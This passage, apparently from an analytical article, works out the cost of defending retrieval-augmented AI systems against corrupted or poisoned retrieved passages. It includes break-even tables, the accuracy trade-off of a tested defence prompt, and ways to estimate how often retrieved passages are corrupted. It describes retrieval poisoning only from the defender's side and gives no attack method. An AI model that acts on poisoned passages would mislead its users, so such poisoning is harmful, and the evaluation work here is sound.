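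| Harm of a false answer, in lost correct answers | Break-even share of corrupted questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

A film quiz might belong in the first row and a drug-dose assistant in the last. If a defence replaces false answers with correct ones rather than with abstentions, each replacement is worth *w* + 1, because the user also gains a correct answer.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy scores. The five-step prompt that Chen and colleagues tested raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on corrupted passages by 15.1 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 17.7. It would raise overall accuracy only if more than 17.7 / (17.7 + 15.1), or 54%, of questions had corrupted passages, and few collections are that corrupted. MIRAGE, by contrast, scored slightly higher on clean passages than an undefended system in its own test. The main concerns with MIRAGE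 would be the extra computing time and whether the result holds for coordinated falsehoods or private documents.

The hardest quantity to know is *q*, the share of questions whose retrieved passages are corrupted. It differs from the share of false documents in the collection, because an attacker can target popular questions and many false documents may never reach a prompt. A builder can estimate *q* by having people check the passages retrieved for a random sample of real questions. If they find no corruption in the passages for 300 questions, *q* is probably below 1%, at least until someone attacks the system.

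At 1%, the made-up gate could lose no more than about 4 correct answers per 1,000 clean questions if a false answer is only as bad as a lost correct one, or about 20 if it is five times as bad. Measuring losses this small takes thousands of clean questions. A defence that loses no correct answers in a test of 100 clean questions, the number used for RAGuard, could still lose them on up to about 3% of clean questions in use.
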